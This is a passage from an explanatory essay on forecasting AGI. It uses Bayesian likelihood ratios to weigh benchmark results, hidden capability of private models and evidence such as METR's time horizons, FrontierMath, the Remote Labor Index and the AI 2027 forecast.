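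The formula for *a* and *b* also means that the ratio for AGI can't exceed *a* / *b*, which is 2.5 in this example. This is because one system's successes, however many, can only convince the forecaster that the system is strong. A ratio of 2.5 would raise the forecast from 20% to 38%. To go higher, the forecaster needs evidence about something else, such as whether the system can do other kinds of work.

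Benchmark averages can also count the same evidence twice. Lin and Lin added copies of existing benchmarks to their table and recalculated the ranking. The copies moved models by an average of 1.95 places when all benchmarks had equal weight, but by only 0.63 places when benchmarks with similar descriptions shared their weight. Sharing weight made almost no difference to how well the ranking predicted other results, so it mainly protects against duplicates.

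### Allowing for hidden capability

The forecast should also allow for filters that hide what AI can do. Suppose the independent evaluator tested a public model on a small budget. A strong system might pass this test 30% of the time and a weak one 10%, a ratio of 3. On a generous budget, the chances might be 60% and 30%, a ratio of 2. If these ratios apply directly to AGI and the five reports count as two, a pass on the small budget takes the forecast to 52%, compared with 42% for a pass on the generous budget.

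The budget also affects how much a failure lowers the forecast. A failure on the generous budget has a ratio of 0.57 and would cut the 26% forecast to 17%. On the small budget, the ratio is 0.78 and the forecast would fall only to 22%.

Private models affect the predicted date of AGI more than the strength of the evidence. If they make the forecast four months too late, a forecaster who had put 6% on the year after the deadline should move about 2 of those percentage points to before the deadline. Private progress would have to be much more than four months ahead to offset a large discount.

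A forecaster can check a discount by working out how far the forecast should fall if a quarter passes without an impressive announcement. Someone who wouldn't lower the forecast in that case has no reason to raise it when an announcement comes. Suppose the chance of an impressive announcement this quarter is 90% if AGI is coming by the chosen year and 75% if it isn't. An announcement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and raises the forecast from 20% to 23%. A quarter without one has a ratio of 0.4 and should lower the forecast from 20% to 9%.

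### Which question does the evidence answer?

A discount corrects the strength of evidence but can't make that evidence relevant to a question it doesn't address. An AGI forecast depends on whether AI can do a task at all, how reliably it does it, how broad its abilities are, and whether they are economically useful.

| Evidence | Direction of bias | What is known of the size | Question it can answer |
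|---|---|---|---|
| Announced breakthrough with no count of attempts | Makes AI look too reliable | Varies widely; Aletheia needed 700 attempts for 13 correct answers to the intended problem | Is it possible at all? |
| Developer's benchmark score | Usually up | About 1 point on a multiple-choice exam, 21 points for o3-mini on FrontierMath | Is it reliable on these tasks, in the developer's set-up? |
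| Developer's scores on many benchmarks | Up, if different versions earned them | Unknown | Is it broad, within the subjects tested? |
| Independent test on problems fixed in advance | Down, if it covers only public models or has a small budget | Unclear; solved Erdős conjectures went from 2 to 17 of 68 in two months, partly because of a newer model | Is it possible at this price, and how reliably? |
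| METR's time horizon | Up for work a program can't mark, down for private models | New tasks alone may have cut the doubling time from 165 to 131 days | Is it reliable on self-contained software tasks? |
| Remote Labor Index | Up if an AI judges the work, unclear with human judges | An AI judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, people gave it 6.3% | Is it broad, and good enough to sell? |
| Randomised trial of real work | Down, if keen users stay away or the models are old | Unknown | Was it economically useful to these people? |
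| Users' estimates of time saved | Up | 39 percentage points in METR's first trial | Do people find it helpful? |
| Failures that critics collect | Down | Unknown without the number of prompts | Can it still fail at this? |

The most spectacular evidence, at the top of the table, mainly shows whether something is possible. If a forecaster defines AGI as AI that can do most jobs, a famous proof is weaker evidence than a modest result that covers many occupations.

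### What would 60% on FrontierMath have meant?

*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, the forum post about OpenAI's o3 scores, shows how hard it can be to infer research ability from a benchmark score. The writer imagined that the next model scored 60%, twice o3-mini's score. The new model might have improved from an eighth-grader's level to a ninth-grader's at writing proofs. Or o3-mini might already have solved the problems that were easier than they looked, so that the new model had to reason like a researcher to solve the rest. The writer couldn't tell which. The score would have been about equally likely either way, so its likelihood ratio for research ability was close to 1.

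Few outsiders could have helped. The writer noticed that the first sample problem on the benchmark's website made no sense as stated, and nobody seemed to have reported this in four months. The problem's author replied that models had apparently understood what he meant. A problem contributor added that some problems were much easier to guess than others, which made any overall percentage hard to interpret.

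The writer recommended tests that people can connect to something familiar, such as a competition, a job or the length of a task, and wanted mathematics tests to require proofs. Several later evaluations fit this description, including First Proof and the Remote Labor Index.

The sceptical view also needed correcting. The post's writer had doubted that more thinking time would help o3-mini, but added a note after reading Glazer's comment. The advice not to over-update was right about what the public could do with o3-mini, but a forecaster who took it as a reason to expect little progress in proofs would have been surprised by that summer's olympiad results.

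### Turning the gap into time

A forecaster can also accept the score and estimate how much longer it will be before AI can do the real work, instead of shrinking a likelihood ratio. The AI Futures Project did this in its forecast for a "superhuman coder", published with its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. A superhuman coder is an AI that does the coding in AI research better, faster and more cheaply than a leading company's best engineers, which is a narrower target than AGI.

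One of the project's methods estimated when AI would master RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems, and then added time for each remaining gap between the benchmark and real engineering work. For example, engineers work on longer projects with larger codebases, and they often have no automated check on whether they are on the right track.

This is a sensible place to apply the discount, because it doesn't dispute that the AI earned its score. But the gap estimates are mostly guesses. The project's forecasters got median dates of 2027 and 2028, while another team using the same forecasting model got 2032. Critics complained that the parameters had been chosen to fit the forecasters' intuitions. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, agreed that many of the parameters had little empirical support, though he thought METR's data gave the forecasting model some basis.

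Forecasters can convert a gap in task length into a delay by counting how many times the time horizon must double. If AI needs a time horizon eight times as long for real work as for the benchmark, the delay is three doublings, or 13 months at METR's 131-day doubling time. If it needs one about a thousand times as long, the delay is ten doublings, or more than three and a half years. Two forecasters who made these different assumptions could agree on every published score and still differ by two and a half years about the date of AGI.

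Lifland also gave an example of evidence that should move forecasters in opposite directions. When METR's data suggested that horizons were doubling every four to seven months, he thought someone who gave AGI by 2027 a 50% chance should lower that estimate a little, someone at 20% to 25% should hardly change it, and someone at 10% or less should probably raise it.

This is consistent with Bayes' rule, because "no AGI by 2027" covers both moderately fast and very slow progress. Suppose the evidence has a 30% chance of appearing if AGI arrives by 2027, 50% if progress is only moderately fast, and 10% if it is very slow. A forecaster who starts with 50%, 40% and 10% for these three possibilities should lower the chance of AGI by 2027 to 42%. One who starts with 10%, 20% and 70% should raise it to 15%. A published discount that suits one forecaster may therefore be wrong for another, even if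 they agree about the filter.

### Forecasters who guessed too low

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If discounting were good practice, cautious forecasters should have a good record, so this finding is a serious problem for the assumption that AI evidence is mostly hype.

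The case against discounting a score is clearest when the forecast question is about published scores. Suppose a model's true score is 60%, but the developer publishes 65% by choosing the best run. A year later, the true score is 75% and the developer publishes 80% in the same way. A forecaster who corrects the 65% to 60%, predicts the 15-point gain perfectly and answers 75% will be 5 points too low. Choosing the best run raised the published score in both years, so the forecaster should have added the gain to the uncorrected 65%.

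But selective reporting probably isn't the main reason for such errors. In the earlier example of a new test and steadily rising ability, the score went from 2% to 12% and then to 50%. Someone who saw the first two scores and expected another 10-point gain would have predicted 22%. Forecasting questions are often about new, difficult benchmarks, so many are asked just before scores start to rise quickly. The institute's finding doesn't show whether its experts discounted the evidence too much, extrapolated badly or misjudged the technology.

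Forecasts of AI's practical effects, unlike forecasts of its scores, have sometimes been too high. Experts expected AI to speed up the developers in METR's first trial, but it slowed them down. In the biology trial, forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices with chatbots would succeed. Underestimating scores while overestimating usefulness suggests that people should take the scores seriously but discount the step from scores to work. However, two small trials of 2025 models can't establish that pattern, and different people made the forecasts.

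Some surprises are harder to attribute to selection. METR measures time horizons itself, so developers' choice of what to announce can't explain why Cotra underestimated them. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the finished work, also rose steeply in about a year, even if better harnesses account for part of the rise. Anyone who had assumed that benchmark progress would hardly carry over to freelance work should now use a smaller discount.

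A discount is most fairly tested against outcomes that nobody can select afterwards. Before a pre-registered trial or a new round of First Proof, a forecaster could write down two predictions, one taking companies' reports at face value and one discounting them. If the face-value predictions are closer over a dozen such outcomes, the discount is too large.
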